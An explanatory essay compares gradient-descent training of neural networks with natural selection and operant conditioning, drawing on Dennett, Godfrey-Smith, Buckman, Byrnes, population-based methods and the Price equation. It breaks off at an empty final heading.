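# Is gradient-descent training Darwinian selection, Skinnerian reinforcement or neither?

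## How neural networks are trained, and the three comparisons

Engineers use gradient descent to train almost all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers so that the function's outputs improve by some numerical measure. Because no programmer writes the resulting behaviour, people have turned to older theories of how well-adapted behaviour can arise without anyone designing it.

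Some writers compare training to natural selection, the process Charles Darwin used to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings. Others compare it to operant conditioning, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's term for learning in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less frequent in similar situations. A third group holds that training is neither, because each step uses information about how to improve that breeding populations and conditioned animals don't receive. People draw different predictions about the goals of AI systems from each view.

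### One step of training

A neural network's adjustable numbers are called parameters. A language model combines input text with its parameters through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The loss measures how wrong those outputs are. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

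The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope measures how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly while all the others stayed fixed. A slope of 3 means that a tiny increase in the parameter raises the loss by about three times as much, and a slope of −3 means that the increase lowers it by that amount. An engineer could estimate the gradient by nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network, but with billions of parameters that would take billions of runs. Backpropagation computes every slope in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule of calculus from the output towards the input.

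Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats a short cycle. The training program draws a random batch of examples, runs the network on them, averages the loss, computes the gradient of that average, and moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of each step. The method is "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data, so its slopes only estimate the slopes for the full dataset.

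A network with a single parameter *w* shows the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1. The batch holds two examples: input 1 with right answer 2, and input 2 with right answer 4. The network puts out 1 and 2, which are off by 1 and 2, so the average squared error is 2.5. The slope of that error at *w* = 1 is −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* moves to 1 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1.5, and the error on the same batch falls to 0.625. Further steps bring *w* closer to the best value, 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same slope would have moved *w* to 3.5 and raised the error to 5.625, because a slope is a reliable guide only near the point where it was calculated. The program had only the slope at 1 to indicate how the error would change. It did not try out 1.5 before moving there or compare it with any rival value.

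The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six open language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 379 billion parameters and was pretrained for 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 33.6 million tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.00014. The team used AdamW, a variant of SGD that smooths the gradient over recent steps, rescales each parameter's update separately and shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Mathematical results about plain SGD therefore apply only approximately to such a run.

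### The phases of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives a huge body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model, and the loss at each position depends on the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The model's outputs don't affect the text it receives later. The text supplies the correct token at every position, even if the model would never have produced it.

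The resulting system continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, completing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

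Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, counted only the response tokens, not the prompt tokens, towards the loss in its experiments. The update still works token by token, as Lambert points out, and it still pushes the model towards one particular text.

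In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and a scorer gives each whole answer a number, the reward. The scorer may be a second network fitted to human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the method for human preferences as making the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used batches of 256 prompts with eight sampled answers to each, or 2,048 scored answers per batch. Lambert stresses that, unlike fine-tuning on demonstrations, the reward shows what a better response is like without supplying one to copy, and also shows what to avoid.

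Reinforcement learning of this kind still moves the parameters along a gradient. The usual methods, called policy gradient methods, use the sampled answers and their scores to estimate how the expected reward would change with each parameter, then adjust the parameters to raise that reward. But they have no gradient for the scorer itself. The training program receives black-box feedback, meaning a score of 1 or 0 for each answer without any information about which change to the answer would have raised the score. "Gradient-descent training" therefore covers both procedures in which the data supply the target and procedures in which the model's own attempts are scored, and a comparison may suit one but not the other.

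The order of the phases can also vary. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the team trained the pretrained network further on more carefully chosen text, then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. They merged the copies' parameters into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning took 8.6. A habit seen in the finished model therefore did not necessarily come from reward.

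### What selection needs and what conditioning needs

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Suppose green and brown beetles live on brown soil, birds find the green ones more easily, and young beetles mostly have their parents' colour. More of the brown beetles survive to breed, so the brown share of the population rises. If all the beetles were brown, there would be no colour difference for selection to act on. If young beetles did not inherit colour, the effect would disappear in a generation, and if birds ate both colours equally, only chance would change the shares. This description does not involve genes or explain how the variants arise.

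Darwinian selection requires a population, and a training run has just one network in it at a time. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats SGD within a single run as development, comparable to the growth of one organism. The population consists of whole trained models, which developers copy, modify, use to train successors, or abandon. Something like this happens on a small scale inside any large project. Before the main *K2-Horizon* run, the team trained small models at two batch sizes, tried nine learning rates for each, kept the best, and used the more successful batch size for the largest model. This is variation and retention in a fairly literal sense, though people made the choice without using a gradient. The later positions differ on whether anything within one run also counts as a population, such as the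 different answers a model might give to a prompt.

In operant conditioning, an animal emits a behaviour, and the consequence changes how often it repeats that behaviour. An emitted behaviour is one the animal produces of its own accord, unlike a reflex, which a stimulus triggers. For example, a rat exploring a box happens to press a lever, receives food, and later presses the lever more often. This change occurs within a single animal and involves no reproduction. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doesn't count pulling back from a shock as learning unless the animal also responds differently the next time. He also reserves "operant" for training that adds new behaviours to an animal's repertoire, and uses "instrumental" for the broader category, which includes changes in how often an animal does things it could already do. Many writers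 use "operant" for both, which causes confusion when they ask what reward does to a language model.

Reinforcement learning appears to have all the parts of conditioning: an answer, a score and a changed probability. Pretraining fits much less well, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens that someone else wrote, and no act of its own has a consequence.

### Dennett's tower and the missing floor

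The philosopher Daniel Dennett put selection and conditioning on a single scale, which he called the "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Creatures on each higher floor have better ways of producing options and eliminating the bad ones. He described the tower in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) and more fully in *Kinds of Minds* (1996).

Darwinian creatures are the most basic kind. Mutation and recombination produce varied organisms, and those with better designs survive, but no individual improves during its life. Skinnerian creatures can also change during their lives. They try one action after another until something works, and a positive or negative signal adjusts the probability that they will repeat it. The signal depends on inborn reinforcers that natural selection had to set correctly, because a creature with reward and punishment reversed would soon die.

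Above them are Popperian creatures, which test options in an inner model of the world before acting. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who remarked that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The inner model need not be a replica of the world. Pilots learn from flight simulators, but even a pilot who had only read a book about what can go wrong would have a large advantage over one who found out in the air. The top floor holds Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory. They take tools from their culture, above all words, and so benefit from tests that others have carried out. A creature can belong to several floors at once, as humans do.

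Dennett placed the neural networks of his day on the Skinnerian floor of his tower. In *Learning and Labeling* (1993), he had already grouped associationism, behaviourism and connectionism as "ABC learning", meaning the slow shaping of an animal or a network by its environment. The tower is based on a stronger thesis, which Godfrey-Smith traces to a 1975 paper, that whenever something becomes better adapted, a process of generating and testing must underlie the change. Dennett never gave this up. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he called his four creatures caricatures, but in the same passage he maintained that any account of learning that does not beg the question must repeat something like natural selection.

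If that thesis is true, it nearly settles the question about gradient descent in advance. Training produces well-adapted behaviour, so it would have to involve selection somewhere, and the only remaining question would be where.

Godfrey-Smith argues that the tower is missing a floor, for animals that learn by association without trial and error. In Pavlov's experiments on classical conditioning, dogs heard a bell before their food and came to respond to the bell. To learn this, a dog only has to pick up that one event predicts another. It does not have to try anything, or register any outcome of its own actions as good or bad. Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can do this "Humean", after David Hume's theory of how ideas become associated. Using an older term, he describes the process as "instructive" rather than selective. It can run on very simple machinery, such as a connection between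 two nerve cells that strengthens when both are active together.

Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes largely from a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Classical conditioning has been found in nearly all the main groups of animals that have a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons, while learning by trial and error has been found much less consistently. If the pattern holds, natural selection produced classical conditioning first and only later produced trial-and-error learning, which is itself a selection process. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that this evidence is uncertain. The review lists what experimenters have managed to show, and an animal may be missing from the list because it was given the wrong experiment.

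A more basic objection is that the two kinds of learning may not be separable. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has pointed out that one can describe most experiments either way. Perhaps the rat at the lever has learned only that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a bell might. Godfrey-Smith replies that this expectation would give the rat no reason to press. The rat would expect food whenever it happened to press, but something that responds to reward would still have to make it press.

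This reply seems right, and it also helps with language models, although Godfrey-Smith was writing about animals. Pretraining adjusts a model to what follows what in text, without rewarding anything the model does. It would therefore fall into the gap he found in Dennett's tower, though it is not classical conditioning, which does not use backpropagation. Dennett's label "ABC learning" obscures this gap by putting everything from Hume through Pavlov to Skinner under one name.

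Godfrey-Smith also sees the abilities beyond the Skinnerian level as a network rather than a tower, because abstraction, causal reasoning, imitation and the use of mental maps seem to occur in different animals in different combinations. He thinks Dennett set the bar for Popperian creatures too low. Dennett admitted fish and many invertebrates because they use information from their surroundings to narrow down their options, but by that standard classical conditioning would be enough to qualify. To fit the generate-and-test pattern, a creature needs something inside it that assesses the consequences of its options. The same caution applies to a gradient, since something can steer behaviour without having tested any alternatives.

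He does agree with Dennett that selection is in a sense primary overall, since natural selection produced the instructive mechanisms. A defender of the tower can fall back on this weaker claim, but it would show little about neural networks, because even if scientists found backpropagation by trial and error, backpropagation itself need not work that way.

### A model with three answers

We can compare the positions using a question with three possible answers, A, B and C. The model currently gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B is right.

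In pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, the training text contains B, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of B's probability, 0.3, which is about 1.20. In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer according to its probabilities, and a scorer returns, say, 1 for B and 0 for A or C, so the expected reward is 0.3. Eight sampled answers would typically include about four As, two or three Bs and one or two Cs.

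Someone who sees training as selection can treat A, B and C as three types in a population, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Someone who sees it as conditioning can treat them as three responses that a single learner gives with those frequencies. Someone who rejects both comparisons will say that the probabilities are only a readout of the parameters, which a training step changes directly, and that this change also alters the model's answers to other questions.

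Each of these positions requires an account of what varies, what does the testing, and what carries the result forward. In the beetles, colour varies, birds do the testing, and inheritance carries the result into the next generation. In the rat, actions vary, food is the test, and a lasting change in the nervous system carries the result forward. In a neural network, the parameters carry the result forward, but the variants and the test are harder to identify. The sampled answers and the scorer are at least plausible candidates in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, however, the text supplies B without the model having tried anything, and it is not obvious that there are any variants to test.

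## The view that training is evolution and the trained network an evolved creature

Several writers think pretraining is the phase that most resembles evolution, although it is also the phase where variants are hardest to find. They reason mainly from the overall course of training, in which a long and expensive process produces a network, its parameters then stop changing, and the network handles new situations with whatever the process built into it.

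The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, thinks that AI training looks so unlike human learning because people compare the wrong things. He compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In his analogy, pretraining compresses a huge body of text into parameters much as evolution compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. A deployed model then works through a stream of tokens much as a person learns from a stream of experience. He also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as evolution, because they too use gradient descent.

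In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro use the comparison with evolution to answer an argument against Noam Chomsky's theory of an inborn universal grammar. Some scholars argue that because language models master grammar without built-in rules, children could do so too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that the models evolved language rather than learning it in the relevant sense, so their success is not evidence about how children do. They call the models "Darwinian creatures", which are on the lowest floor of Dennett's tower. In their analogy, the space of possible parameter settings is the population, each gradient step is a small mutation, the archive of human text is the environment, and the need to predict that text is the selection pressure.

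Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's main example is a Dutch contraction. Speakers can shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in *dat is goed* ("that is good"), but not in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Parents don't teach this rule, yet children follow it. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think language models come to follow it too because parameter settings that break it predict text less well and gradually disappear. They call this convergent evolution, like the separate origins of similar traits in unrelated animals.

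The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein made a related comparison earlier, in *Direct-fit to nature* (2020). They describe evolution as a blind fitting process and argue that neural networks also fit the world by brute force, adjusting millions of parameters to millions of examples without working out the underlying rules. But they think brains learn this way too, so their paper supports a likeness between evolution and learning in general, not Buckman's claim that training resembles evolution *instead of* human learning.

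### The premises of the argument

The argument starts from the fact that training is slow and needs a great deal of data. Hasson and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. At five million a year, a person would have heard 100 million words by age twenty. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times that number. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro write that a person would need 2,855 years to read the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 model, but they got this figure from ChatGPT.

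The gap is real, but it shows only that training is unlike a person's learning. It may also have a simpler cause, which is that a child starts with a brain evolution has already shaped, while a network usually starts with random parameters, so training may have to do the work of both evolution and childhood. The numbers don't support Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's stronger claim that a model passes through more "generations" than life on Earth has. The largest K2-Horizon model had 450,000 pretraining steps, whereas Hasson and colleagues put the generations of life in the trillions.

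The next premise is that training is blind to what it builds. Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 parameters, trained on points from a sine wave with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range very well but failed on inputs outside it, up to −15 and 15, because it had fitted the curve without finding the rule that produced it. They compare this to an organism that dies outside the niche its species has adapted to.

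Evolution is also blind in another way, since mutations arise whether or not they would help. Gradient descent is not blind in this second way. In the one-parameter example in the previous section, the slope of −5 gave the direction to move *w* before anything had moved. Evolution and training both proceed without a plan or any understanding of the result, but Pavlov's dogs also learned to respond to the bell without these.

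The argument also relies on the finished model being fixed. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, and van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe a Darwinian creature as a frozen snapshot that cannot change its behaviour through experience. But developers choose to freeze the parameters and can resume training whenever they like. The argument also conflicts with the other version of the view, Buckman's analogy, which requires the finished model to change its behaviour through experience by learning in context. If he is right, a language model is no more a Darwinian creature in Dennett's sense than a human being is, even if something like evolution produced it.

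The last premise, that flexible learning comes after training, has the best experimental support. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) applied a principle from evolutionary biology to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The principle is that genetic evolution suits features of the environment that stay the same over many generations, while plasticity (the ability to adjust within a lifetime) does better when the environment changes faster and gives the organism reliable cues. The researchers treated learning in the parameters as evolution and in-context learning as plasticity, and found that the principle accurately predicted how the networks' learning unfolded.

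This counts in favour of the analogy, because it led to a correct prediction that someone might not otherwise have made. But the principle should hold for any system with a slow, lasting way of storing information and a fast, temporary one, whether selection or something else fills the slow store.

### Whether a training run contains a population

Whether training is literally a Darwinian process depends on how we define one. Godfrey-Smith (2009) gives a careful and fairly generous definition in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. A Darwinian population is "a collection of particular things" that can evolve by natural selection (quoted in the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). It needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, as in the beetle example. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes reproduction, in which existing individuals cause a new individual of broadly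 the same kind to exist, from growth, in which the same individual continues in a changed form.

An ordinary training run looks like growth, because each step overwrites the run's only network.

Training also differs from selection in the order of events. In selection, variants exist first, and the environment then determines which of them last. The early geneticist Hugo de Vries, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes in his later textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, called selection a sieve that acts only after a step has been taken. SGD calculates each change from the slopes and keeps it whatever the result. When too high a learning rate made the error worse in the one-parameter example, SGD would have taken its next step from the worse value, whereas selection would have had both values available and favoured the old one.

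Godfrey-Smith points out that neither Darwin's summary of natural selection nor the geneticist Richard Lewontin's requires random variation. Selection can work on variants that already tend to be useful, so the common objection that gradient steps, unlike mutations, aren't random is weaker than it looks. The problem with treating SGD as selection is that nothing selects among the variants after they arise.

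One reply that defenders of the evolutionary view could give, and that Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro do give, is that the population consists of all the settings the parameters could have. But possible settings are not particular things, and they don't have offspring or compete for anything. If unrealised possibilities could form a population, a ball rolling downhill would be undergoing selection among the places where it might have been.

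A better reply is to treat each version of the network as a new individual, the offspring of the version before it. Godfrey-Smith's account allows this, because he thinks reproduction has no sharp boundary. The trunks of an aspen grove grow from a shared root system, and biologists disagree about whether they are new trees or parts of one tree. A retrovirus contributes no matter to its offspring, since the infected cell makes them. A prion, a misfolded protein, "reproduces" by making another protein fold in the same wrong way, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a very dubious case because the other protein already existed. Successive versions of a network resemble prions more than aspens, but they could still count as a lineage.

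Even so, every version in that lineage has exactly one offspring. A family with one child in each generation may change a great deal over the centuries, but not because some members had more children than others. The lineage reply therefore supports describing training as descent with modification, but not as selection.

Godfrey-Smith allows that processes can be Darwinian to different degrees, but training is not even a marginal case, because it lacks differences in reproduction, one of the basic ingredients of selection. He rates populations partly by how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how far differences in reproduction depend on the individuals' own properties. Training does well on fidelity, because each step alters the parameters only slightly, and on smoothness, without which gradients would be of little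 use.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't involve a population of networks either. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare it to sexual selection, in which peahens, for example, choose between peacocks. But human raters choose between answers from the same model, so any population in this phase would consist of answers.

Buckman can accept most of this, because he offers an analogy and calls it imperfect. He also notes that, under certain assumptions, a trait in an evolving population changes on average in the direction of the fitness gradient, so backpropagation would be a much more efficient way to calculate the same update. Such a result would connect the direction of change in the two processes, but a training run would still have no population.

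### Evolution as the designer of a learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that evolution is relevant to AI, but he compares it to the work of the engineers who write a model's code rather than to training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the code for training and running the model, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model.

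Byrnes defines the analogy he opposes by three features: an outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one. Evolution and the human brain have all three, including the last, since people can answer hard questions without evolving further. He expected engineers to design a learning algorithm themselves instead, as they had designed every successful one before, and he expected it to keep learning while in use.

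*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for his mapping. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and its rules for changing connections. In AI, engineers choose the architecture, the starting parameters and gradient descent as the rule for changing those parameters. On this view, gradient descent is the counterpart of the brain's learning rules, which evolution produced. Byrnes replied that this was basically correct, but that another school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If evolution put a great deal of specific knowledge into the brain, pretraining does more of what evolution did, and Buckman's comparison is stronger.

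The main mappings differ in what they treat as the genome:

| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of learning within a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Gradient descent | Parameters | In-context learning |
| Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro | Gradient descent | Architecture | None given |
| Byrnes | Engineers' design work | Training code | Gradient descent |

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's position on this point shifts. They call the network's architecture a "digital genome", because it limits what training can produce without settling the details, and they compare it to universal grammar. But gradient descent never changes the architecture, so if the architecture is the genome, training is what happens to an organism after it has received its genes, which is Byrnes's view. Elsewhere they say that the *trained* model should contain something like universal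 grammar, and they predict that it should therefore learn a new human language from little data but struggle, as people do, with an artificial language that breaks the rules of universal grammar. The experiment would be worth doing, but confirming the prediction would show only that training had produced human-like expectations about language, which it could have done without selection.

Parameter counts also support Byrnes's view. Buckman himself raises the problem that large models have more parameters than human DNA has room for. Godfrey-Smith puts the DNA in a human cell at about 6 billion bases, while the largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters. The brain has over 100 trillion adjustable connections between nerve cells. Parameters are also connection strengths, so comparing them with the brain's connections seems natural. A reader of Buckman's post replied that the essential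 part of a model is probably much smaller than its parameter count suggests, which may be true but is hard to check.

Byrnes's mapping doesn't easily explain the differences that Buckman started from. People learn from far fewer examples than gradient descent needs, and they rarely lose one skill abruptly when they learn another, as networks can. Byrnes can answer that some learning algorithms are better than others and that evolution found a good one. In-context learning is a harder problem for him. He admits that GPT-3 "sorta" learns in its earlier layers and applies the results in its later ones, but he doesn't count this as the kind of learning that general intelligence needs, because people constantly update what they know and then build on it. His forecast about how engineers will reach general intelligence depends on that judgement, but his mapping doesn't. The mapping fits the mechanism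 of training better than Buckman's does, because gradient descent repeatedly revises a single network, much as learning within a lifetime repeatedly revises a single individual.

### An experiment with both processes

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built a system that uses evolution to choose the networks' starting parameters and gradient descent to train them. It begins with a population of small networks with different random parameters. Each network trains briefly by gradient descent, and the program then scores it. The three best become parents. Their offspring inherit the parameters the parents had before training, with a little random noise added. A network's learning thus affects how many offspring it has, but the offspring don't inherit what it learned. Biologists call the influence of learning on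 evolution under these conditions the Baldwin effect.

One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone each produced networks with perfect scores. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the network averaged 5.28 steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.88. Yet its choices between left and right were consistent, and they matched those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

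The other task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. Again the combined method did not produce a network that could do the task at birth. But the evolved networks learned much faster when Midler and Vazquez then trained them by ordinary gradient descent. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs, or passes through the data, to reach the target, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Networks with no evolutionary history also separated plants from animals first and finer categories later, whereas the evolved networks separated all the levels at about the same time.

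If the population stayed at its initial 100 networks, and each trained for 100 epochs per generation, the evolutionary phase used about 40 million epochs to save about 1,450. It would reduce total training only if many later learners shared the benefit, as the members of a species do. The evolved networks also learned the same task as their ancestors, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* suggested evolving them on a range of tasks instead.

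The same reviewer asked for a test that repeats the cycle of brief training and added noise without choosing the best networks, to find out how much of the effect comes from selection. The speed-up is large, but until someone runs that test, we can't credit all of it to selection. Another reviewer pointed out that researchers had already studied very similar methods, going back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in 1987.

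The design is an example of a training system with a real population. Many networks exist at once, they differ before the test, and some leave more copies than others. Gradient descent has the role Byrnes gave it, learning within a lifetime. But Midler and Vazquez built this division of labour into the system, so we can't judge from their results whether it also describes ordinary pretraining correctly.

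### Selection among whole models

Literal selection does occur around ordinary training runs. One example is hyperparameter search, in which developers try different settings, as the K2 Team did on small models. Byrnes doesn't think this vindicates the evolution analogy, because the search adjusts only a few numbers in an algorithm that people designed.

Population-based training is closer to breeding. Engineers train many copies of a network in parallel with different settings. At intervals, the program overwrites the worst copies with the parameters of the best and slightly alters their settings. This meets all of Godfrey-Smith's conditions, but the offspring inherit what their parents learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Midler and Vazquez took care to prevent this kind of inheritance.

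Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at different points in a run. They may compare several and release the best, or go back to an earlier one when training goes wrong. Checkpoints therefore supply the differences in reproduction that the lineage reply lacked, since some versions have several descendants and others have none. But developers choose among a limited number of checkpoints, and gradient descent produced the differences between them.

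On the largest scale, developers select among finished models. The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that this is natural selection in the full sense. Models vary, a modified model keeps most of its parent's traits, and developers copy some models much more than others. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the most popular have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. Models need people to copy them, but as bturtel says, this does not rule out natural selection. Retroviruses also depend on the cells they infect to build their offspring, and they clearly evolve.

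This population still differs from a typical biological one. How often developers copy a model depends on its price, its licence and its maker's reputation as well as its abilities. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about culture, where a song may spread because a record company promotes it. He also thinks Darwinian explanations of culture weaken as people combine more sources and do so more intelligently. AI developers routinely do this when they merge models, borrow training methods from competitors and redesign architectures. Their choices resemble a plant breeder's more than those of the birds that ate the green beetles, and can favour traits, such as a pleasant manner, that no one wrote into the loss.

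## The mathematical link between selection in a population and a gradient step

Buckman noted that a trait in an evolving population can move, on average, in the direction of the fitness gradient. Biologists derive this result from the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the gradient measures, so it covers both pretraining, which follows the gradient of the loss, and reinforcement learning, which follows the gradient of the expected reward.

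### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types, each with a share *q* of the population and a value *z* of some trait. A generation later, the type's share is *q*′ and its trait value is *z* + Δ*z*. The type's relative fitness *w* is *q*′/*q*, so a value of 1.2 means its share grew by a fifth. The average of *w* across the population is 1, because the new shares add up to 1.

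The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one. Writing Σ for a sum over all the types and replacing *q*′ with *qw* gives:

change in average = Σ*qw*(*z* + Δ*z*) − Σ*qz* = (Σ*qwz* − Σ*qz*) + Σ*qw*Δ*z*

Because *w* averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with more of the trait tend to have above-average fitness. The Price equation is therefore:

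change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term. The other term, the transmission term, is the fitness-weighted average of the differences between parents and their offspring.

Suppose half the beetles in the example are brown (*z* = 1) and half are green (*z* = 0), with relative fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. The selection term is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so selection alone would raise the brown share from 50 to 60 per cent. If a tenth of the brown beetles' young hatch green, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the brown share ends at 54 per cent.

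Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. This holds even if the true relation between them isn't a straight line. For the beetles, the selection term is 0.25 × 0.4, which is again 0.1. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sees Darwin's basic argument in this product, since selection does nothing if the trait doesn't vary or has no association with fitness.

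### A population that takes a gradient step

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, applied the selection term to the parameters of learning systems. For example, a population of networks might have one parameter each, with half at 0.9 and half at 1.1, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.01. If relative fitness rises with the parameter at a slope of 2, the networks at 0.9 have a fitness of 0.8 and those at 1.1 have a fitness of 1.2. In the next generation, 40 per cent of the networks are at 0.9 and 60 per cent are at 1.1, so the mean is 1.02.

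The mean moves by the variance times the slope, 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A single network that starts at 1 and climbs a slope of 2 with a learning rate of 0.01 also ends at 1.02. The population's variance plays the same role as the learning rate.

The two processes differ after this step. Selection has reduced the variance to 0.0096, so the same slope would now move the mean by 0.0192, and the mean would stop moving once all the networks had the value 1.1. Without mutation, selection can't move the mean past the most extreme value in the population. A gradient step can reach new values, as in the first section's one-parameter example, where *w* went from 1 to 1.5 although no network had ever had that value.

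Selection also depends on relative fitness. If every network left the same number of extra copies, the upper half's relative advantage would shrink and the mean would move less. But adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its slopes, so gradient descent would take the same step.

With several parameters, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. It lists how much each parameter varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose two parameters each have a variance of 0.01, their covariance is 0.005, and only the first affects fitness, with a slope of 2. Selection moves the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.01, because networks with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other. Plain gradient descent would leave the second parameter unchanged. Biologists call this multi-trait version the Lande equation.

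### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank generalises the Lande equation into a law with four parts:

change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is usually the slope of performance. The metric determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. Bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps. Noise covers random changes that average to zero.

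| Process | Force | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of relative fitness against each trait | Covariance of the traits in the population | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Newton's method | Slope at the current point | Inverse of the curvature at that point | None |
| SGD | Slope estimated from a batch | Learning rate, the same for every parameter | None |
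| Adam | Slope estimated from a batch | Learning rate divided by the recent size of each parameter's slopes | Momentum |

Newton's method is a classic way to find the lowest point of a function. In the one-parameter example, the slope of the loss at *w* = 1 is −5 and the curvature is 5, so the slope rises by 5 for each unit of *w*. Dividing the size of the slope by the curvature gives a step of 1, which takes *w* straight to its best value, 2. The K2 Team's AdamW builds on the optimiser Adam. In Frank's scheme, AdamW's shrinking of the parameters is a bias. The scheme can also include Bayesian updating, with degrees of belief in place of population shares.

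Frank treats the origin of these metrics as one of the main differences between learning algorithms. A biological population's covariance comes from its history, and strong selection uses up that variation. Engineers choose a learning rate, while Newton's method calculates its metric from the loss.

Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the population converge on its mean, so that the best-fitting slope across the population becomes the slope at a point. He also observes that the size and direction of the update depend only on the terms of the law, not on each type's share of the population, so the formula can equally describe a single list of parameters.

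The algebra is correct, but the variance shrinks to zero as the members of the population become identical, and the variance was the metric that scaled the gradient into a step. With zero variance and a gradient of 2, selection moves a population of identical networks by 0 × 2 = 0. A single network moves under gradient descent only because an engineer has supplied a learning rate in place of the variance. Frank acknowledges that something else replaces the covariances in this limit. The equation keeps its form, but the process no longer has the differences between members that made it selection.

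He suggests that a kind of population still remains, because SGD averages the slopes from a batch of examples and Adam draws on the series of positions the network has passed through. But the examples are data and the earlier positions are the network's own past, so neither is a set of rival networks that leave more or fewer copies.

### Random mutations that follow the slope

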